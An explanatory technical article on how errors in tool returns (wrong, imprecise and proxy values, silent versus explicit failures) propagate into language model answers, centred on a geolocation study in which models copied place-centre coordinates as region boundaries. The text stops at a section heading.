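# Error propagation in tool-augmented language model pipelines

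## What a tool-augmented pipeline is and how its errors differ

A tool-augmented language model pipeline is a chain of programs in which a language model writes an answer using values from other programs. These may include a search engine, a scanner that turns a printed page into text, a database, or a geoparser, which finds place names in text and links them to coordinates. The program that supplies a value is the upstream stage, and the language model that uses it is the downstream stage. The value itself, whether a number, a passage or a list of records, is the tool return. The final answer can be wrong even when the model copies the tool return accurately, because the return may be incorrect, or correct but unsuited to the question.

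### How a tool return becomes part of an answer

A tool's output usually has to become text in the model's prompt before it can affect anything. There are two common ways to do this.

In a fixed preprocessing stage, a developer decides in advance that a program will run on every input and that a template will paste its output into the prompt. *Coordinates from Context* (Masis and O'Connor, 2025) used such a stage to locate places that a text describes without naming. A lookup supplied coordinates for each place the description named, and a template turned them into sentences such as "Arabian Sea has a longitude of 63.002662154702726 and latitude of 12.4368972". The language model received the description and these sentences and produced the coordinates of a region. It did not choose the lookup and could not repeat it with a better query.

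The other arrangement lets the model request the tool. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a description of get_weather, a tool that takes a location. The model replies with a request to run get_weather for Paris. The application runs the code and gets back a record with the temperature 25 and the unit C. It then sends the model the whole conversation again, with the record added, and the model writes, "The weather in Paris today is 25C."

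According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, the model gets only the tool's description and the result. It doesn't run the tool or receive its code. The model receives the same thing whether the 25 came from a thermometer, a forecast or yesterday's cache, unless the developer included the source in the description or the record.

A model that calls its own tools can repeat a query or try another source, but it also writes the query, so an error can start with the model itself. Once the tool's output is in the prompt, it is a few characters among many others and looks much the same whether or not the model made the call. Those characters can look more precise than they are. For example, the last decimal place in the longitude given for the Arabian Sea represents roughly the width of an atom, even though the coordinate marks the middle of a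 sea.

### Wrong, imprecise and proxy values

If get_weather looks up "Paris" and picks Paris, Texas, instead of Paris, France, it returns a wrong value. The result still has a temperature and a unit, and the model's sentence still reads smoothly. OpenAI's sample definition of the tool guards against this by asking for a city and a country. *RITE* (2026) evaluates shopping agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools along the way. The paper sorts wrong values into near-duplicate entities (Paris, Texas, would be one), changed profile attributes, numbers shifted into another range, and stale data.

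An imprecise value is correct but less specific than what was requested. For example, a geocoder, a program that turns a place name or address into coordinates, may have no record of a street and return the centre of the town instead. The town is correct, but the point may be two kilometres from the requested address.

A proxy value is a correct value for one quantity that is used in place of another. Masis and O'Connor's prompts give the longitude of Brazil's centre as −53.189 and that of its western limit as −73.983. If a model has only the centre and answers "How far west does Brazil reach?" with −53.189, it has copied the number correctly but missed the border by well over 2,000 kilometres.

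A better lookup fixes a wrong value, and a more precise source fixes an imprecise one. Neither helps with a proxy value, because the upstream stage already worked correctly. The pipeline has to fetch a different quantity, or the model has to treat the number as a proxy.

### When an error matters

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave an early formal statement of when a tool error does harm. Write o for the tool's output, o* for the ideal output, and d(o, o*) for the distance between them. Let ŷ be the final answer and s its score on the task. There is then a threshold ε such that

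d(o, o*) > ε ⟹ s(ŷ | o) < s(ŷ | o*)

A tool error larger than ε makes the answer score lower than it would have with the ideal output, while an error within ε can be ignored. Sun and colleagues, who also tested models with a deliberately broken calculator, give the example of a household robot whose object detector labels a tomato as an apple. The mistake ruins a task that involves the tomato, but mislabelling a loaf of bread in the same kitchen would do little harm to that task.

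The threshold therefore depends on the task rather than the tool. If a tool returns the town centre instead of a street address, the result is good enough for a weather forecast but could send an ambulance to the wrong street, even though o, o* and the distance between them are the same in both cases. A tool's accuracy on its own benchmark is thus a weak guide to the damage its errors will do in a pipeline. For example, a detector with a better score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, may still fail on the tomato.

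The same notation divides up the causes. Let i be the input to the tool, c the context available to it and t the tool itself, with asterisks again marking the ideal. The output stays within its threshold if all three components stay within theirs:

d(i, i*) < ε_i and d(c, c*) < ε_c and d(t, t*) < ε_t ⟹ d(o, o*) < ε

A tool call can go wrong because the input is faulty, such as "Paris" with no further detail. It can also go wrong because context is missing, as when a robot has not yet opened the cupboards, or because the tool itself is faulty, such as a search engine with an incomplete database.

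This scheme does not detect errors caused by proxy values. Given an accurate request for Brazil, the geocoder correctly returned its centre, so o equals o* and d(o, o*) = 0, which is below any threshold. Replacing o with o* would therefore not correct the wrong answer about the border. One could redefine o* as the value that the task needed, in this case the western limit. The distance would then be large, as it should be, but o* would no longer be what a perfect geocoder returns for a request for the centre. The fault would lie in the choice of what to request or how to use the result, not in the tool. The categories in *RITE* leave a similar gap, because they define an error as a contradiction with the source evidence, and a proxy value contradicts nothing.

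*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audits biology databases that agents query, and its definition of silent failure does cover the case. A silent failure meets three conditions: the call appears to succeed; the result is partial, altered, unclear or otherwise "insufficient for the intended task"; and neither the agent nor the user gets a proper warning. Brazil's centre qualifies because the result is compared with what the task needs, not with a correct return. However, no formula settles what counts as sufficient, so someone has to judge each case.

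### Explicit and silent errors

An explicit error comes with an error message. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a working weather tool returns the text "15 degrees". When the weather service is down, the application can instead return a description of the connection failure, marked as an error with an is_error flag. A silent error has no such mark. For example, the tool might return "15 degrees" when the temperature is 25. Singh and colleagues contrast a timeout that is reported to the user with a database that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records".

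Whether an error counts as explicit also depends on where the message goes. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools. According to *Errors* in its documentation, a tool error with the flag isError reaches the model, which can try to recover, while a protocol error never does. An application that hides such a failure by returning an empty list or an old value turns an explicit error into a silent one.

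Agents recognize explicit errors much more often than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) disrupted one tool call in each of many multi-step tasks and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent. The 58.8% figure somewhat overstates their ability to detect wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. A second language model coded these reactions and agreed with a human coder on about 86% of a sample, so the exact figures are uncertain, but coding errors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirty points.

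Proxy values are usually silent. Nothing has failed, so no program has a reason to raise a flag.

### What a geoparser does and what a point leaves out

A geoparser works in two steps, which *Should We Ask an LLM?* (Welscher, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes as recognition and resolution. Recognition finds the words in a text that name a place. Resolution links each name to a real location by choosing among places that share the name and returning coordinates or an entry in a gazetteer, a directory of places. "Lebanon" may be the country or a town in Connecticut, and only the surrounding text can show which. Wrong values tend to enter at this choice. When Welscher and colleagues asked nine language models to identify the administrative areas of places mentioned in news articles, the models missed the district for about 90% of the mentions located in Gori, a municipality in the country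 of Georgia. The researchers suspect the models confused the country with the US state.

A geocoder covers the second half of this work. In the example in Google's *Geocoding request and response*, the address 1600 Amphitheatre Parkway comes back as latitude 37.4222804 and longitude −122.0843428, with the status "OK" and the label ROOFTOP, meaning precision down to the street address. Much rougher results also come back with the status "OK". Only the label differs:

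- RANGE_INTERPOLATED marks an estimate between known points. Google's *GeocodeResult.Granularity* gives the case of number 1650 placed halfway along a stretch that runs from 1600 to 1699.
- GEOMETRIC_CENTER marks the middle of a street or a region.
- APPROXIMATE marks a result that is approximate in some other way.

A separate field, partial_match, indicates that the geocoder matched only part of the request. For example, a query for "Hillpar St, Bristol" produces partial matches for both Henry Street and Henrietta Street.

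The geocoder's output does indicate its imprecision, but only in these fields. A pipeline that forwards only the latitude and longitude drops this warning, so the imprecise value reaches the model as a silent error.

A place's size can be lost in the same way. The result format in Google's *GeocodeResult* can hold both a point and a bounding box, a rectangle defined by minimum and maximum longitude and latitude. A developer who keeps only the point may be discarding an extent that the geocoder supplied. The record also contains a viewport, a rectangle for displaying the place on a screen. Google notes that San Francisco officially includes the Farallon Islands, which a viewport should probably leave out. Anyone who treated the viewport as the city limits would be using another proxy value.

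A point reduces both the Eiffel Tower and Brazil to a pair of numbers. In Masis and O'Connor's prompts, which use boxes, the tower is 0.004 degrees wide and Brazil is about 39. Given only the centres, a model has to infer the difference in size from the names and its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from training. A box gives width and height but not the outline, so Brazil's box includes all of Bolivia and Paraguay. Polygons would keep the outline, but Masis and O'Connor know of no practical end-to-end geocoding system that uses them. They used boxes and found that models with correct place centres in the prompt often produced regions that were far too large.

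### Scoring a predicted region

Geocoders are usually scored by distance error, the distance between the predicted centre and the true one. Averaging this error can mislead. The two Parises lie about 7,800 kilometres apart, so one wrong Paris among a hundred otherwise perfect answers gives a mean error of 78 kilometres, the same as if every answer had missed by 78. Welscher and colleagues raise a related objection, that distance scores mix whether the right place was chosen with how well the geocoder turned that choice into coordinates.

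Distance error also ignores size, so Masis and O'Connor use three measures from earlier work by Egoitz Laparra and Steven Bethard to account for it. Area precision is the share of the predicted area that lies inside the true region. Area recall is the share of the true region that the prediction covers. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

Take a true region 4 kilometres wide and 3 kilometres high, with an area of 12 square kilometres, and three attempts at it:

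| Predicted box | Its area (km²) | Overlap (km²) | Area precision | Area recall | F1 | Distance error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 6 km, same centre | 48 | 12 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 × 1.5 km, same centre | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 × 3 km, shifted 2 km east | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |

The shifted box has the worst distance error and the best F1. The other two boxes have the same F1 and a perfect distance error, although one is four times too large and the other four times too small. Only comparing precision with recall distinguishes them. Masis and O'Connor calculate F1 for the whole test set rather than for each item, so a single F1 score cannot show whether a model tends to draw its regions too large or too small. Low area precision with high area recall indicates regions that are too large.

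## Place-centre coordinates used as region boundaries

Including correct place centres in the prompt helped most models, but it made the regions drawn by two of the best-informed models less precise. Masis and O'Connor had expected the centres to make the predicted regions more precise. They read the models' written working and found that models often used the centres of neighbouring places as the region's edges.

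### The task and the set-ups

The test descriptions come from GEOCODE, which Laparra and Bethard (2020) introduced in *A Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Complex Geographical Description Parsing*. They built it by linking the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles to shapes in OpenStreetMap, a map database that volunteers maintain. They kept the 360,187 paragraphs that link to at least two other mapped places and contain a spatial word such as "north" or "between". In a sample of 4,000 that they rated by hand, only 22% both located the place by its relation to others and had a map link for every place mentioned. From that sample they prepared a test set of 1,000 descriptions, which mention 5.3 other places on average.

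Masis and O'Connor split the task into two functions. Let d be a description and M = {m₁, …, mₙ} the places it mentions. The first function, the recaller g, looks up each place:

g(mᵢ) = qᵢ

Here qᵢ is geographical information about the place, such as the coordinates of its centre. The second function, the reasoner f, turns the description and this information into a bounding box b:

f(d, M, g) = b

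The recaller is the upstream stage and the reasoner, a language model, is the downstream stage. Masis and O'Connor compared three ways of filling the two roles:

- The Direct set-up has no recaller, so the reasoner sees only the description. This is a no-tool control: the same task given to the same model without the tool's information.
- In the Geoparser-augmented set-up, the prompt also contains the centre of each mentioned place. Masis and O'Connor first took the centres from OpenStreetMap, to imitate a geoparser that makes no mistakes (an "oracle"), and then from the Google Maps geocoder.
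- In the End-to-end LLM set-up, one language model supplies the centres from its parametric knowledge and another draws the box.

They used centres because, in their account, traditional geoparsers cannot supply boxes, although the geocoder result that Google documents has a field for one.

In their slides, Masis and O'Connor use the example of a lake on the border of two Minnesota counties. The recaller returns three centres, at latitude and longitude (45.739, −95.761), (45.773, −95.155) and (46.723, −94.686). None of them lies inside the lake's bounding box, which runs from 45.869 to 45.949 in latitude and from −95.163 to −95.049 in longitude. A rectangle around the three centres would contain the whole lake but would have about 116 times the area of its bounding box.

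The reasoners were open Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Masis and O'Connor also fine-tuned Llama 8B and Qwen 14B on 13,000 of the uncurated GEOCODE descriptions, with a separate version for each set-up. These are the "tuned" models below.

Masis and O'Connor decided to use a geoparser after a preliminary test of three models. They first asked each model for the bounding box of a place identified by name and country, such as "Hotel Astoria, in Denmark". They then asked for the box of the same kind of place, giving only a description and the centres of the places it mentioned. The average distance error was 222 to 333 km with the name and country, depending on the model, and 36 to 92 km with the description and centres. (The study's text gives the latter errors as under 35 km, but its tables give 36.2, 82.9 and 92.4 km.) Masis and O'Connor conclude that the models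 reason about geography better than they recall it. The test somewhat favours reasoning, though, because the centres of nearby places already indicate roughly the right part of the world, and a guess somewhere among them would often have a small distance error.

### The Gulf of Oman

One test description begins with "a gulf that connects the Arabian Sea with the Strait of Hormuz", which is the Gulf of Oman. Llama 70B answered it once from the description alone and once with correct centres for the places mentioned. The edges of its two boxes, in degrees, compare with the true ones as follows:

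| Edge | True value | Without coordinates | With coordinates | Source of the value with coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 56.27 | 54.98 | 51.20 | Longitude of the Persian Gulf's centre |
| South | 22.48 | 22.98 | 12.44 | Latitude of the Arabian Sea's centre |
| East | 61.80 | 66.42 | 63.00 | Longitude of the Arabian Sea's centre |
| North | 25.95 | 26.75 | 32.65 | Latitude of Iran's centre |

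Each of the four edges in the second answer matches a coordinate of a supplied place centre to three decimal places, and the model's working shows which place each one came from. The values are correct for those places, but the model used them as proxies for the gulf's edges. For example, Iran lies along the gulf's northern shore, but its centre is about 745 km north of the gulf's northern limit. The Arabian Sea's centre is more than 1,100 km south of the southern limit. The resulting box includes all of Oman and the United Arab Emirates.

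The true box is 5.533 degrees wide and 3.463 degrees high, an area of 19.16 square degrees. The box that Llama 70B drew with coordinates measures 11.806 by 20.211 degrees, or 238.61 square degrees, and contains the true box completely:

Area precision = 19.16 / 238.61 = 0.08
Area recall = 19.16 / 19.16 = 1.00

The box it drew without coordinates measures 11.434 by 3.767 degrees, or 43.07 square degrees. It misses a strip along the south of the gulf, so the overlap is 5.533 × 2.963 = 16.39 square degrees:

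Area precision = 16.39 / 43.07 = 0.38
Area recall = 16.39 / 19.16 = 0.86

F1 is therefore 0.15 with the coordinates and 0.53 without them. A degree of longitude gets shorter away from the equator, so square degrees are not a true unit of area, but correcting for this still gives a precision of 0.08 for the larger box. The distance error is also smaller without the coordinates, at roughly 180 km compared with 270 km.

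Llama 70B did not simply take the highest and lowest numbers on the list. It considered the longitude of Pakistan's centre, 71.25, for the eastern edge but rejected it because the gulf lies between the Arabian Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. It chose 63.00 instead, which was closer to the true value than its own earlier guess of 66.42. The coordinates therefore improved one edge and made the other three less accurate.

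A better choice from the same list would have given a good answer. The longitude of the Strait of Hormuz's centre (longitude 56.20, latitude 26.45) is within 7 km of the gulf's true western limit. A box with this point as its north-western corner, Oman's centre for its southern edge and the Arabian Sea's for its eastern edge would have had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 1.00, which is better than the answer Llama 70B gave without coordinates. Picking those values takes hindsight, but copying a centre can work when the place is small and sits at the boundary in question, which is true of a strait at the mouth of a gulf but not of Iran.

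Llama 405B and the tuned Qwen 14B made nearly the same mistake. Without coordinates, their western edges were 58.24 and 58.0. With coordinates, both used the centre of the Persian Gulf (51.2) for the western edge, Iran's for the northern, the Arabian Sea's for the eastern and Oman's for the southern. Using Oman made their boxes smaller than Llama 70B's, but precision still fell from 0.52 to 0.14 for Llama 405B and from 0.56 to 0.14 for the tuned Qwen, while recall rose to 1.00 from 0.42 and 0.58. The three models' western edges had differed by more than three degrees without coordinates, but with them all three models gave the same edge, which was wrong by five degrees.

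### Results on all 1,000 descriptions

Masis and O'Connor selected the gulf to illustrate the error, so it can't show how the models did in general. The next table gives averages for the whole test set. The first number in each cell is the Direct result, and the second is the result with correct centres from OpenStreetMap.

| Model | Distance error (km) | Area precision | Area recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
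| Llama 70B | 120.0 → 82.9 | 0.200 → 0.166 | 0.171 → 0.428 | 0.184 → 0.239 |
| Llama 405B | 69.0 → 92.4 | 0.305 → 0.164 | 0.205 → 0.413 | 0.245 → 0.235 |
| Qwen 14B | 1,156.4 → 152.1 | 0.058 → 0.134 | 0.050 → 0.498 | 0.054 → 0.211 |
| Qwen 72B | 114.7 → 36.2 | 0.113 → 0.191 | 0.162 → 0.368 | 0.133 → 0.251 |
| Tuned Llama 8B | 88.9 → 28.0 | 0.132 → 0.237 | 0.094 → 0.186 | 0.110 → 0.208 |
| Tuned Qwen 14B | 1,944.1 → 135.9 | 0.037 → 0.165 | 0.122 → 0.499 | 0.057 → 0.248 |

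The untuned Llama 8B is missing from the table because its boxes had almost no overlap with the true regions in either set-up.

Supplying coordinates raised recall for every model, usually by a lot. Precision fell only for Llama 70B and Llama 405B, which had the highest precision without coordinates and so had the most parametric knowledge to lose. With coordinates, their precision was almost identical, at 0.166 and 0.164, although Llama 405B has nearly six times as many parameters. This would be expected if both models built their boxes from the same list of centres and made little use of their parametric knowledge. For the other models, the supplied centres replaced much poorer guesses, and precision improved even where the boxes were too large.

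The ratio of recall to precision gives an idea of the size of the boxes. For a single prediction, let A be the predicted area, G the true area and X the overlap. Then

recall / precision = (X / G) / (X / A) = A / G

so the ratio is exactly how many times too large the box is. For Llama 70B's answer with coordinates on the Gulf of Oman, it is about 12.5. Averages over many descriptions don't obey this rule exactly, but the ratio is still suggestive. It rises from 0.86 to 2.6 for Llama 70B and from 0.67 to 2.5 for Llama 405B. The tuned Llama 8B is an exception. Its ratio stays below 1 in both set-ups, so its averages give no sign that it drew regions too large.

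High recall is also easy to get on this test. Laparra and Bethard's program, which ignored the text and returned the combined area of all the places mentioned, reached a recall of 0.928 with a precision of 0.005. The rise in Llama 70B's recall from 0.171 to 0.428 is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the descriptions better. A program that always drew a rectangle around the supplied centres would be a more informative comparison, because it would show what score is possible by copying alone, but Masis and O'Connor did not include one.

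Oversized regions can also occur without a language model copying coordinates. Laparra and Bethard wrote a grammar by hand that translated descriptions into geometric operations, and its regions also tended to be too large. Its rule for phrases like "23 kilometres south-west of Krasnystaw" wrongly based the new region's width on the size of the reference place. The village of Równianki in Poland therefore got a region scaled to the towns used to locate it, with a precision of 0.052 and a recall of 1.00.

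Masis and O'Connor report that their best models beat this grammar, which had an F1 of 0.240 and answered only 53% of the descriptions. The margin is small, and the scores aren't quite comparable because the grammar was scored against the smallest rectangle, at any angle, around each target, while the models had to predict boxes aligned with north and south.

### Why the measures disagree

Correct coordinates from the tool improved Llama 70B's distance error, recall and F1 but lowered its precision. With them, Llama 405B did worse on every metric except recall.

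F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. Llama 70B started with low precision (0.200) and low recall (0.171), and a large gain in recall outweighed a modest loss of precision. Llama 405B lost nearly half of its precision, and doubling its recall didn't make up for that. Masis and O'Connor suggest the geoparser to users who care most about recall or distance, and a large model without one to users who care most about precision.

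Distance error can change for reasons that have little to do with how a region is drawn. One common mistake was a missing minus sign, which would move the Minnesota lake almost 10,000 km, to Mongolia. Masis and O'Connor counted these flipped signs in 100 random answers per model. Qwen 14B made 15 without coordinates in the prompt and one with them. If each flip added 7,000 km of error on average, 14 fewer flips per hundred would lower the mean error by 980 km, nearly all of the improvement from 1,156.4 to 152.1 km. In that case, most of the gain came from having the right sign in the prompt. Flipped signs don't explain the improvement in the tuned Qwen 14B, whose error fell by 1,800 km while its flips fell only from three to one.

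### Coordinates from a real geocoder

The results above used correct coordinates. Masis and O'Connor also ran the two tuned models with centres from the Google Maps geocoder, which can pick the wrong place or find nothing. With these centres, the tuned Llama 8B's distance error rose from 28.0 to 152.2 km, while its F1 fell only from 0.208 to 0.196.

A few very bad answers could produce this pattern. The model answered all 1,000 descriptions in both conditions, so its total error grew by 124,200 km. Sixteen answers that chose the wrong Paris, 7,800 km away, would account for that increase. They would barely change F1, because a box that misses its target scores zero whether it is 50 km away or on another continent. So the rise in distance error doesn't mean the typical answer got much worse.

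The tuned Qwen 14B's distance error rose from 135.9 to 240.9 km, but its F1 improved from 0.248 to 0.266. Its coverage (the share of descriptions that got a usable box) fell from 96.1% to 90.8%. Lower coverage can make a model look better here because Laparra and Bethard's scoring, which Masis and O'Connor follow, averages precision over the answers given but recall over the whole test set. A model that skips a hard description loses recall but avoids a low precision score.

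Coverage explains only part of the improvement. If the lost answers had all scored zero and every other answer had stayed the same, precision would have risen from 0.165 to about 0.175, but it rose to 0.203. Recall fell from 0.499 to 0.384, also more than the missing answers could explain. The boxes themselves therefore probably changed, and the scores are consistent with smaller ones. The geocoder may have failed to find some of the mentioned places, which would leave fewer distant centres to stretch a box. The higher precision does not show that Google's coordinates were better than the correct ones.

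The End-to-end set-up, in which Llama 70B supplied the centres from memory and a tuned Qwen 14B drew the boxes, did worse, with a distance error of 627.5 km and an F1 of 0.167. Compared with using correct centres, recall was almost the same at 0.496, but precision fell from 0.165 to 0.100. Copying the centre coordinates as boundaries would produce this combination if some of the remembered centres were far off, because one stray point enlarges the box, but the box still covers as much of the true region.

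### How strong the evidence for copying is

The evidence that models copied place-centre coordinates comes from Masis and O'Connor's own reading of the outputs. They write that models across families and sizes did this "often", and that larger and tuned models seemed to reason more about which coordinates were relevant. Their conference poster lists copying as one of two common errors, but they counted only the other, flipped signs. The study therefore doesn't show what share of answers copying affected or how much of the lost precision it caused.

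The individual examples are still convincing. The prompt contains all four of the numbers 51.197, 12.437, 63.003 and 32.648, and a model is very unlikely to arrive at them by chance. The digits alone are enough to identify their source, whether or not the written working is a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. They don't explain why a model would use these values instead of its own knowledge.

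When given coordinates, the models often wrote out several steps before the final box, whereas without them they typically wrote only the box. The study didn't test the effects of the coordinates and the extra written reasoning separately, so any difference in results between the two set-ups may not be due to the coordinates alone.

The prompts also contain a mistake. In the Geoparser-augmented version, both worked examples given to untuned models swap the labels for longitude and latitude. The Champ de Mars, the park beside the Eiffel Tower, has a longitude of 48.855 and a latitude of 2.296, which would put it in the Indian Ocean off Somalia. South America has a latitude of −109.712, although the same prompt gives −90 as the minimum. At least one test description, for the Gulf of Oman, has the right labels, so a model given it saw one convention in the examples and the opposite one in the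 question. The examples for the Direct set-up contain no coordinates, so this mistake could have hurt only the models that had the tool.

The worked examples probably didn't cause the copying. Masis and O'Connor removed them when they tested the tuned models, and the tuned Qwen 14B still built its Gulf of Oman box from supplied centres. Llama 70B, which did see the examples, put every copied longitude and latitude on the correct axis. However, in the first example, the northern edge of the Eiffel Tower's box is 48.859, the same number that the prompt gives for the centre of Paris. This is a coincidence, but it means that one of the two example answers has an edge equal to a supplied centre.

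All the results come from single runs. The sample code that the account tmasis provides with the tuned Qwen 14B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face sets the temperature to 0.7, at which a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the experiments used a similar setting, a difference of 0.01 in F1, like the one for Llama 405B, could be chance. The fall in that model's precision, from 0.305 to 0.164, is much harder to attribute to chance.

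The study also covers only English descriptions from Wikipedia, but language models can interpret relative descriptions in other settings. In *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025) tuned a model on notes, from several regions and in several languages, about where biologists had collected specimens. On average, the model placed 65% of the records within 10 km of the correct location. However, it gives only single points, so these results don't show whether a model would draw a region too large.

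### Newer models

Masis and O'Connor tested models from 2024 and 2025, and ran the Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched off. A later benchmark, *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on coordinate tasks without tools. The models averaged over 95% on questions about the bounding box around a list of points, but even the best model named the city at a given coordinate only 23% of the time. So these models are very good at the calculation behind the oversized boxes, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they would recognize when a box is based on the wrong points.

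Copying a supplied coordinate can also be correct. In *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 had to locate 365 places in New Zealand from specimen notes and each specimen's coordinates. The researchers replaced each place name with "Kolombo" so that the model couldn't rely on memory. For Kauangaroa, one note gave a specimen's location as "Near Fordell at Kolombo". GPT-5.1 checked that this specimen's coordinates were consistent with the two other notes, rounded the coordinates and gave them as its answer, which was about a kilometre from the true location. The answer had to be a point, and according to the note the specimen came from the place itself, so its coordinates were a good proxy.

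Over all 365 places, GPT-5.1's median error was 1.80 km when it explained its reasoning. A statistical method that weighed the same clues did slightly better, at 1.43 km. But GPT-5.1 had the lower mean error, 5.89 km compared with 8.95 km, because it made fewer extreme mistakes.

Current models still need supplied values for precise locations. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 70 street-level questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, such as which pharmacies lie inside a given rectangle. The model averaged 3.1% without tools and 99.3% with mapping tools over three runs. Those tools keep each place's full shape in a database and pass the model an identifier for it, so a later search can use the outline of a building or area. The model doesn't have to work out where a region ends from a pair of coordinates in its prompt, as Llama 70B had to for the Gulf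 of Oman.

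## Models of how an error changes along a chain

Llama 70B used the latitude of Iran's centre as the northern edge of the Gulf of Oman. If the prompt had put that centre 100 km further north, the model would presumably have put the edge 100 km further north too. Simple mathematics shows when such copying is a reasonable policy and what happens to an error when more stages follow.

### How much of an error a stage passes on

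For small errors, the error in a stage's output is roughly

e_out ≈ s × e_in + m

Here e_in is the error in the tool return, s is the sensitivity, or how far the answer moves when the tool return moves by one unit, and m is the error the model would have made even with a perfect tool return. The sensitivity is 1 for a model that copies a coordinate, ½ to each coordinate for a model that averages two, and 0 for a model that ignores the tool.

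When a model uses a proxy value, the error is in m. The value for Iran's centre was correct, so e_in was zero, and the whole error in the northern edge came from how Llama 70B used that value.

If e_in and m are unrelated and each averages out to zero, their squares add:

σ_out² = s²σ_in² + σ_m²

where σ is the typical size of each error. In a longer chain, every later stage multiplies the error it receives by its own sensitivity. Sensitivities below 1 shrink an early error and sensitivities above 1 enlarge it.

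Subtraction often enlarges errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example in which one agent reports a company's cost of sales as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, an error of 13%. The next agent then calculates a rise of 8.3% on the year before. That rise implies a cost of about $65.7 billion for the earlier year, so the correct figure would have given a fall of 4.0%.

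The formula stops working when a small change in the input makes the output jump. Adding "Texas" to "Paris" moves a geocoder's answer by 7,800 km. The useful measure of these errors is how often they happen.

### Copying a value or combining it with a guess

Suppose a geocoder is within about 5 km in 80% of cases and 150 km off in the other 20% because it picked the wrong place. Without the tool, the model's guess is typically 25 km off. Treating these distances as exact keeps the arithmetic simple.

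Copying the geocoder gives a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of

√(0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 150²) = √4,520 ≈ 67 km

This is far worse than the guess's error of 25 km, although copying improves the answer four times out of five. Copying also has a higher mean error than the guess, at 34 km against 25 km, but a lower median error, at 5 km against 25 km.

The median depends only on the middle case, which is a good lookup as long as fewer than half of the lookups fail. The mean counts every kilometre equally, and the root-mean-square error gives large misses extra weight, so choosing one of these metrics for a benchmark means deciding how much large misses matter. With these distances, copying has the better median when the geocoder's failure rate is below 50%, the better mean below about 14%, and the better root-mean-square error below about 2.7%.

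A fixed tolerance, like the threshold of Sun and colleagues, can favour either system, depending on its value. With a tolerance of 10 km, copying succeeds 80% of the time and the guess never succeeds. At 50 km, the guess always succeeds and copying still fails 20% of the time.

The model could also combine the two values. The standard method is inverse-variance weighting, which gives the tool's value the weight

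w = (1/σ_t²) / (1/σ_t² + 1/σ_m²)

and the model's own estimate the remainder, where σ_t and σ_m are now the typical errors of the tool and of the model's guess. If the two errors are unrelated and average out to zero, no other fixed weighted average has a smaller expected squared error. With typical errors of 67 and 25 km, the geocoder gets a weight of only 12%, and the root-mean-square error of the blend is about 23 km.

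That is barely better than the guess, because the blend gives up most of the benefit of good lookups to limit the damage from bad ones. The model does much better if it copies the geocoder's answer when that answer is within, say, 75 km of its own guess, and keeps the guess otherwise. This works because the two are 20 to 30 km apart when the geocoder is right and 125 to 175 km apart when it is wrong.

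| Policy | Median error (km) | Mean error (km) | Root-mean-square error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the geocoder | 5 | 34 | 67 |
| Keep the model's guess | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Blend with fixed weights | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Copy unless the two differ by more than 75 km | 5 | 9 | 12 |

Real errors overlap more than these, so the comparison would sometimes reject a good lookup or accept a bad one. It also fails if the tool and the model make the same mistake. For example, if a geocoder and the model both place Gori in the US state of Georgia, the two values agree and the comparison accepts the wrong location.

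Averaging several anchors (known places used to locate an unknown one) has the same weakness. If each anchor's error has a shared part and an individual part, the typical error of the average of n anchors is

√(σ_shared² + σ_individual² / n)

With a shared error of 30 km and individual errors of 10 km, one anchor is typically off by 31.6 km and the average of ten by 30.2 km. Adding more anchors cannot bring the error below 30 km, because averaging does not reduce the shared part. For example, the centres of Iran and Pakistan both lie well north of the Gulf of Oman, so their average does too. Inverse-variance weighting that includes the correlation between errors avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it requires measuring that correlation first.

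Some evidence suggests that models combine sources. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, used inverse-variance weighting as the standard for judging nine models that estimated lengths, positions and distances from text, images or both. Llama 4 Maverick did best when it had both. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text alone but used the images inefficiently, so a model can be accurate without weighting its sources well.

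In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four small models an image and a passage that supported different answers, such as a blue sky and a grey one. They blurred the image or replaced words in the passage at random and measured how strongly each model preferred one answer. A weighted sum of the evidence from both sources explained 69% to 86% of the variation in these preferences, depending on the model. A rule that follows only the more confident source explained 45% to 61%.

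This suggests that the models weighed both sources internally, even though each had to give one answer. But blur and scrambled words are visible signs of unreliability, whereas a coordinate for the wrong Paris has as many decimal places as one for the right Paris, so the model can't estimate σ_t from the value alone.

### When stage reliabilities multiply

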